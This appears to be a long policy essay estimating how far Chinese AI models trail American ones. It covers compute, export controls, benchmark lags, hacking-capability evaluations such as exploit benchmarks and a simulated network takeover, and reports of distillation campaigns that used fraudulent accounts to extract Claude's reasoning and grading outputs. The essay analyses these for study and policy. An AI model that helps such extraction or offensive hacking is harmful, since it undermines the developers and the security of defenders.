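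A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that followers improve much faster than this when reaching a capability that someone else has already shown. A commenter objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training, and the author accepted these as important limitations.

The calculation also assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does, and puts the same share of its chips into its biggest training run. Neither is likely to be quite true. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that algorithmic progress includes better training data, which is harder to copy from a published paper than an equation. Some improvements also help more at larger scale, though Ho and colleagues assumed that they save the same proportion of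 compute for small and large models, because they lacked the data to test this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, whose advantage over the earlier LSTM design grows as models get bigger. If many improvements work this way, the leader gains more than the follower from the same discovery.

The real lag is shorter than the calculated one because the calculation leaves out distillation and open weights, which are other ways to catch up. The calculation also works badly when a method is new and nobody has spent much on it. Amodei gave this as the reason R1 arrived only four months after o1.

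### What the calculation implies for export controls

If effective compute grows 24-fold a year for both sides, doubling the leader's compute advantage extends its lead by only ln 2 / ln 24 years, or 2.6 months, however large the advantage was before. Rhodium Group thought strict controls could double the American advantage in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. To get a two-year lead from compute alone, the United States would need 576 times as much as China.

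This makes McGuire's hope for a lead of years look very optimistic. A better argument for controls is that they can slow the growth of China's compute as well as reduce the amount it has. If China's compute only doubles each year while America's quadruples, the lag lengthens by 2.6 months every year. If China's compute does not grow, the lag lengthens by more than five months a year. A lasting restriction on supply therefore sets China back much more than a single large cut, provided that Chinese chipmakers cannot make up the shortfall.

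### Anthropic's disclosure about its own training runs

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much compute American companies used to train their models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had usually been too high.

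Anthropic was advancing the frontier with surprisingly little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Three years of growth at that rate would have taken developers past 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic used less than a tenth of that, and at most about thirty times as much as DeepSeek used for V3.

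But the claim covers only most Claude models, and the exceptions may be the strongest. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion that began the next day, backslashN (2026) took the news to mean that efforts to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute were in trouble. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that a developer using newer methods could match it with 10²⁶.

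Anthropic's figures are strong evidence that efficiency matters, which supports the Chinese argument. They weaken the hope that the size of training runs would keep followers out. But they also count against the assumption that everyone shares the same methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory that used the same 10²⁶ operations would get a worse model unless it discovered Anthropic's methods or obtained them some other way.

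### Whether China has enough chips for one big run

Satellite photographs give some idea of what a Chinese company could train. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

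Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. It is usually compared with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and has about 7% of that site's computing capacity. Horinger looks much bigger when compared with the 10²⁶ operations in Anthropic's disclosure. If its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s did on V3, it could perform that many operations in about six weeks, or about three months at the low end of the estimate.

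In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's customers probably share the site and Huawei's chips are harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will use Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

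Some developers already train models on Chinese chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that updated all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on a Huawei Ascend system. This is a harder test than running the models, but a much smaller one than training them from scratch. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of Meituan's claim as an open question.

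A lack of chips for one large training run is therefore becoming a poor explanation for why China is behind. A lack of compute for the work laboratories do before and after that run is a better explanation.

### Experiments

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, as Lin and Heim argued, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. McCandlish also called it an important foundation for research, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms.

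*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By this formula, a laboratory with equally good researchers but a twentieth of a rival's research compute would progress at 20^−0.45, or about 26%, of the rival's speed. If the rival made its methods six times as efficient in a year, the laboratory with less compute, working alone, would improve its own only about 1.6-fold.

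The exponents are one modeller's assumptions, so 26% is only an illustration, but the example shows how much depends on whether methods spread. A follower that can read about the leader's discoveries gets most of the benefit of the leader's experiments without running them. If the leader stops publishing, the follower has to run the experiments itself, and it doesn't have enough chips.

Tadepalli's evidence comes from Anthropic. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company also gives them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share below half. If so, AI systems that do research will increase the demand for experimental compute, and a country short of chips will benefit less from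 them.

DeepSeek also needed compute for experiments, and High-Flyer's A100s let its engineers test the ideas that later made V3 cheap to train.

### Running the models

DeepSeek had enough chips to train V4 but not to offer the larger version to most customers. After the one-time work of training a model, a company needs more computing power to run it as the number of users grows.

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training. V3's main training run therefore took as much computation as processing some 44 trillion tokens for users, which a popular service handling a trillion tokens a day would do in about 44 days. Serving those users would take more chip time than the training run did, because chips do fewer operations per second when generating text than when training.

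Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had been dropping about 13-fold a year. But people use the savings to ask more of the models. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports tests in which evaluators compared V4's answers after a single round of document retrieval with its answers as an agent that searches repeatedly, with each extra search adding text for the model to process. Even on 196 easy factual questions, the agent gave the better answer 110 times and the simpler method 43 times.

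Heim's argument about "virtual employees" is strongest here. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute alone at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. By Cottier and Bye's figures, all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 add up to about 690,000.

### What Huawei can supply

Huawei's newer chips are better, but it cannot make nearly enough of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. That month Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The shortage is a problem for Di's plan to win over the rest of the world, since foreign customers can download Chinese models but will have to run them mostly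 on someone else's chips.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, is now the scarcest component. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more of it, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, however, Nvidia's chips should do nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times in 2026. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030.

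Imports could add to China's computing power faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. American policy on chip sales therefore matters more to Chinese laboratories over the next two years than any computing power they are likely to save through better algorithms that they keep to themselves.

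Running models is the easiest job to move to Chinese chips, because it requires less communication between chips than training does and a fault spoils one answer instead of weeks of work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, the technology site TechNode reported. DeepSeek also plans a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips that will draw about a gigawatt, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. That would be more than three times the 286 megawatts that the buildings Cottier and Bye studied at Horinger can use.

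If the plan works, DeepSeek could serve its customers with Huawei's chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training and experiments. It would then have more compute for research without importing more chips, but other Chinese companies also want Huawei's chips.

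## How long is the American lead?

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and by the end of July several groups had estimated how far it was behind the best American models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb estimated 2.2 months by finding the first closed model with the same score as V4 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek estimated three to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long one. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated about eight months.

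These groups all judged the same model, so the differences come from the tests they chose and how they counted. Much of the wider disagreement about the American lead has the same causes.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) used a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who got what right. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It assumes that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

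pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

This is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and the chance approaches 100% as ability rises. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on their abilities.

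CAISI published the models' abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12.5 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and 58% of the time on a task that V4 solves 10% of the time. On a task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, which is why easy tests make the two models look almost equal.

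CAISI converted the gap from points to months by finding the older American model closest to V4's level. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and found that the American line was usually about eight months ahead.

The single score hides a very uneven set of results. The table compares V4 with GPT-5.5 and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out eleven weeks before V4:

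| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

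In mathematics, V4 matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests that CAISI used. Nearly all of the lag comes from the tests in the last three rows, which DeepSeek's own report left out. CAISI calculated that on the tests the report did include, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's own estimate of a three-to-six-month lag was therefore longer than its chosen benchmarks suggested.

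CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond itself and got the result that DeepSeek had reported, and it did not accuse DeepSeek of inventing scores. A more likely explanation for the difference is that models do better on well-known public tests, because the questions may appear in training data and developers can use the tests to guide their work. PortBench is CAISI's own test and has never been public, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used mostly private. But the hacking test draws on challenges from a university's online platform, so secrecy cannot explain all of the difference. V4 also seems to have been weaker at long tasks with many steps.

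### What critics can say about CAISI's figure

In Stanford University's AI Index, the best American model is just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, which makes the lead look much smaller. That figure is hard to compare with eight months because a percentage gap depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beats V4 by six percentage points on the science questions and by 34 on PortBench, but this doesn't mean the lag is nearly six times as long on PortBench. A small percentage lead can take a long time to close if scores are already near the maximum.

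A better objection is to how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave its five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its tests. V4 took three tests in mathematics but only one in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so those two each counted for a fifth of the total and each mathematics contest for a fifteenth. V4 did badly on both of the heavily weighted tests, and CAISI had to estimate its hacking score from a subset of the samples. The weighting is defensible, since contests that every model nearly aces provide little evidence of which model is ahead. But a different reasonable choice of domains would have given a different estimate of the lead in months.

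CAISI also limited how much text, measured in tokens, a model could process for each task. Using the same limits for every model is fair in one sense, but it puts V4 at a disadvantage, because V4 is so cheap that a customer with a fixed budget could let it work for much longer. In a study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million took OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from handling hacking tasks that take people about three hours to handling ones that take them about ten and a half.

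CAISI is also part of a government that wants to be seen as winning. Its announcement of its first DeepSeek assessment, in September 2025, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a reason to check CAISI's work, but its results have not all favored American models. The 2025 assessment found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but the 2026 assessment found that V4 was cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

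CAISI's main answer to the charge that it picked unfavourable tests is that it committed to the whole set before seeing the results. That rules out choosing tests by their results, but the set could still have happened to suit American models from the start. Outsiders also cannot yet check PortBench, because CAISI has promised a detailed description but not published it. The best independent support for CAISI's assessment comes from Britain's AISI, which tested V4 on a simulated attack that CAISI had not used. V4 did worse than a seven-month-old American model that had not been the best at hacking even when it was new.

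### Why Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI's capability index also combines many benchmarks into one score, but gives a much shorter lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weights models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

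"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months.

Some of the remaining difference from CAISI comes from where the count starts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.45 in November. If K2.6 is considered roughly a GPT-5-level model, as CAISI described V4, it was more than eight months behind. If the count starts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which K2.6 had not yet matched, the lag was five months. Epoch's allowance for error shortens it further.

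Epoch's result is close to CAISI's when measured in points. The average gap in early 2026 was eight points, which Epoch compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement.

Epoch thinks its estimate is probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American laboratories do not always release their best models. The index also did not include V4, since Epoch scores only models with enough public results.

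Epoch also compares open models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing China with the United States. The difference mattered little in the spring of 2026, because the best open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than K2.6, so the best open model was also about the best Chinese model. It mattered more two years earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024. Averages that go back to 2023 therefore make China look closer than it was. The comparison can now also mislead in the opposite direction. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, about three months further back than the best Chinese one.

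### Hacking

Governments have tested AI models more on hacking than in any other domain. A short lag is also most immediately worrying there, because defenders have only that long to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, a range that comes from two kinds of test.

In the first test, models attempted 70 short cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a weakness in a piece of software or breaking a cipher. The easiest suited people with some technical background, and the hardest usually needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best American models from four months before. DeepSeek's V4 matched a model from five months before.

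In the second kind of test, a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model that was almost seven months old. AISI trusted this result less because it had only a few such simulations, and because a model that stops at step 11 may be unable to do that step or may have lost track of a long plan. Even so, this is the second test to suggest that Chinese models are further behind on long jobs than on short ones.

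AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned against assuming that this trend would continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and the Chinese models had so far caught up only with American models that predated them.

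Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave an early indication of how hard it would be to close the remaining gap in cyberattack ability. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week of its launch on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

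In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack six and seven times out of ten. The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months. They called the results preliminary and based their overall rating of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

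Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was better still. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published at the end of September, five months after announcing Mythos Preview, said that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Anthropic wants tighter controls on Chinese companies, so it has some reason to stress how quickly such abilities spread, but it also has reason not to flatter a competitor.

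Epoch AI estimated a somewhat longer lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Lyptus study, which covered models up to early 2026, had put open models 5.7 months behind. Most estimates for hacking therefore fall between four and seven months, and there is no clear sign that the lag shrank further after the summer.

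Outside hacking, too, open models can lag further behind than they do on general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test in which models looked at 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reasoned about the assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. Few developers are likely to have trained models for this test, so it is a useful check on better-known tests.

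### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 looked very different on general tests, at least at first. The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, according to the evaluation company Arena, K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that GPT-5.6 Sol was then a week old and Fable 5 was 37 days old. If K3 had really matched them, the lag was down to a few weeks.

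Scaling01 did not believe Kimi K3 had caught up with the American models, and neither did most of those who looked beyond the headline scores. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought it was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six, because it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also noted that K3's published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than the American models did in similar tests. Raschka calculated that the gap was 95 days on the day Moonshot published K3's weights.

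Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps its scale constant over time. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The method is simple and repeatable, but it measures the lag on the day an open model is released, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If no other open model overtook K3 on this index, the lag had grown from 95 days at the end of July to more than six months by early November. A daily average like Epoch's would be nearly five months for the same period.

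The Chinese article *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two dismal months in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship model after another while Chinese companies released only their smaller, cheaper models. People began asking whether Chinese AI was finished. By this account, K3 had cut the Chinese lag from more than a year to about four months, but many now thought it was growing again.

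Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored higher, at 58. No open model had come so close to the top of that index. On the constant-scale index that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro only matched Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The lag was 52 days if counted to the day customers could first use K3.1 Pro.

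That closeness did not last either. On 3 December the lag was 93 days, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led by 368 points to 337. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the gap had grown from three points in October to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3.1 Pro was the same model throughout, but a newspaper could have declared the race over in late October and reported a comfortable American lead in early December.

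### Has the lag shrunk since R1?

Raschka measured the lag in the same way from May 2024 to December 2026. Four other measures stop by July 2026, but they also allow some comparison over time:

| Measure | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka: general index, on release of the weights | 4.3 months (R1, January 2025) | 3.1 months (K3, July); 2.1 months (K3.1 Pro, November) | Narrower |
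| yaroslavvb: general index, on release | 9.8 months (V3, December 2024) | 2.2 months (V4, April); 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June) | Much narrower |
| Epoch AI: general index, daily average | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May) | Slightly wider |
| CAISI: five domains, some private tests | About 8 months (trend line) | About 8 months (V4, April) | Steady |
| AISI: hacking | 6 to 10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July) | Narrower |

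How fast DeepSeek seems to have caught up depends on which model the comparison starts from. V3 was almost ten months behind and came out less than four weeks before R1, yet the catch-up looks dramatic when measured from V3 and modest when measured from R1. Asia Society's estimate that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three resembles a comparison that starts with V3. McGuire's estimate of six to eight months resembles what CAISI and the hacking tests found. The two estimates probably differ because they draw on different evidence.

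R1 is also a misleading baseline because it was close to the frontier only in some respects. In December 2025 CAISI published results for several generations of Chinese models. R1 solved 25% of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 63% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's V3.1, from August 2025, solved 55%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, solved 56%. K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics contests, but on software repair and both hacking tests it was behind Anthropic's Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old. Chinese models have made much of their progress since R1 in practical work, where R1 was furthest behind.

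The rise in Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap, from three months to four, is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The earlier average covered almost three years and the later one only five months, and an average over such a short period depends heavily on when one or two models happened to come out. Long comparisons have a different problem, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, because tests become less informative as models master them. Its *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and judges each era's models by the benchmarks that mattered then.

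The evidence suggests that the lag between released models has shrunk somewhat since R1 on general tests, and in hacking at least until mid-2026. On the harder and more private tests, it was still six to eight months. These numbers offer little support for Tang Jie's warning in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. Most of Liang's own estimates of the lag are longer than any of these figures.

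A constant lag in months can still mean a growing difference in ability, because American models are improving faster than before. They gained eight points on Epoch's index in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by November. If Epoch has not rescaled the index since May, that was another 16 points in less than seven months. Thezvi made the same point about K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now". In hacking, the Lyptus study found that the length of task a model can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months, the same as the lag it measured for open models. At that pace and with that lag, an open model can always do tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

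### Models that have not been released

All of these estimates measure from the date a company releases or announces a model, but by then the company has already had it for some time, sometimes for months. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and made it available to developers on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. A follower that matched o3 in June 2025 would have been two months behind measured from the release to developers, and six months behind measured from the announcement.

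Chinese companies also hold models back before release, so the true lag is the measured lag plus the time the American company waited, minus the time the Chinese company waited. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it and a Chinese company waits only one month, a measured lag of three months means a true lag of six months. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct.

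American laboratories probably wait longer on average to release a model, because they worry more about misuse of their best models and can afford to use chips on models they don't sell. Moonshot and Zhipu need attention and customers, and gain both by releasing quickly. But outsiders don't know how long either side waits, so any correction for the difference is a guess.

A change in how long companies wait to release models would also distort the trend. If American companies started holding back their best models for longer, the lag between released models would shrink without any Chinese progress. Mythos Preview was a step in that direction because it was not on general sale, and comparisons limited to models that were on general sale understated the American frontier in April 2026.

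People outside Anthropic and its partners knew how incomplete the public comparison had become mainly because AISI had access to Mythos Preview and could report how large a jump it was. GLM-5.3 then showed that withholding a model does not keep its abilities rare for long. Five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3. But Anthropic did not say that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview, and it had been working with Mythos Preview before the announcement.

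## Can followers keep following?

Within about five months, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to matching the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never put on general sale. Anthropic says Zhipu got a good deal of help from American models that were on sale. American officials now argue that Chinese laboratories stay close mainly by learning from such models without permission. If they are right, American companies might lengthen their lead by cutting off access, and the Chinese prediction that nobody can keep a lead would hold only as long as the leader kept selling access to its models.

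### What a leader can keep to itself

Followers learn a great deal from published research. Google's researchers described the transformer in an open paper in 2017. In March 2024 Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, told a panel in Beijing that all large models were still based on it and that "the most basic things are the same" (*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, translated by Bit Wise, 2024). The leading American laboratories have largely stopped publishing, but they cannot recall old papers or stop a rival from rediscovering a method it knows to work, as DeepSeek did after o1. Secrecy probably protects a lead better when the lead depends on hundreds of small improvements, because a rival has to find each one by experiment. Anthropic may have such a lead, if Sam McCandlish is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

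Open weights help a follower more than a paper does, because the follower can skip the most expensive part of training and build on someone else's model. Leading American laboratories can keep followers from building on their best models by withholding the weights, and most do. The best open models are now Chinese, so open weights mainly help Chinese laboratories learn from one another and other countries learn from China.

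Companies have much less control over what their staff know. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to run AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. An employer can sue someone who takes documents, but it can't easily stop a former employee from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

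The remaining route is distillation through a paid service, which requires only the model's answers, not its weights. DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how well distillation can work. DeepSeek's engineers trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples that they had prepared with R1, and it scored 72.6% on an American mathematics competition. When they instead trained the same model with reinforcement learning, it scored 47%, and the training took far more computing power.

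A company that sells public access to its model also supplies the outputs that distillers need, so it can fully prevent distillation only by ending those sales.

### How the accusations grew

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025, nine days after R1's release. It told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, which would breach its terms of service, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). It said it was still reviewing the signs. David Sacks repeated the charge less cautiously for the White House, saying that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025). OpenAI did not publish the evidence.

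A year later the accusations became much more specific. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models by new, better-hidden methods, as Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, which is less than 1% of the total.

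DeepSeek could have gained a lot from its small share of the exchanges, about 150,000. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against set criteria, using the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Followers can also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

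On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, a day after a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on companies that extract American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns but named no company. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. According to ASIS International, he worried that they could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This fits CAISI's finding that V4 did much better on well-known tests than on private ones, though a developer could get the same pattern by simply training hard for the well-known tests.

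The broadest accusation came on 8 September in an advisory from three American security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its foreign brand, Z.ai), and wrote that distillation was the "core—not merely a supplement" of their AI development. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

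The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek don't all fit. The agencies listed American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer still. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind. But most of the listed models could not have helped train the R1 that frightened investors in January. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free.

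They also claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out only about five weeks before K3. If they are right, a follower can put a new American model to use within weeks, although the data can only have gone into the last stages of K3's training.

### How much the companies took

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The periods it covered differ, so the last column of the table divides each total by the length of the period:

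| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
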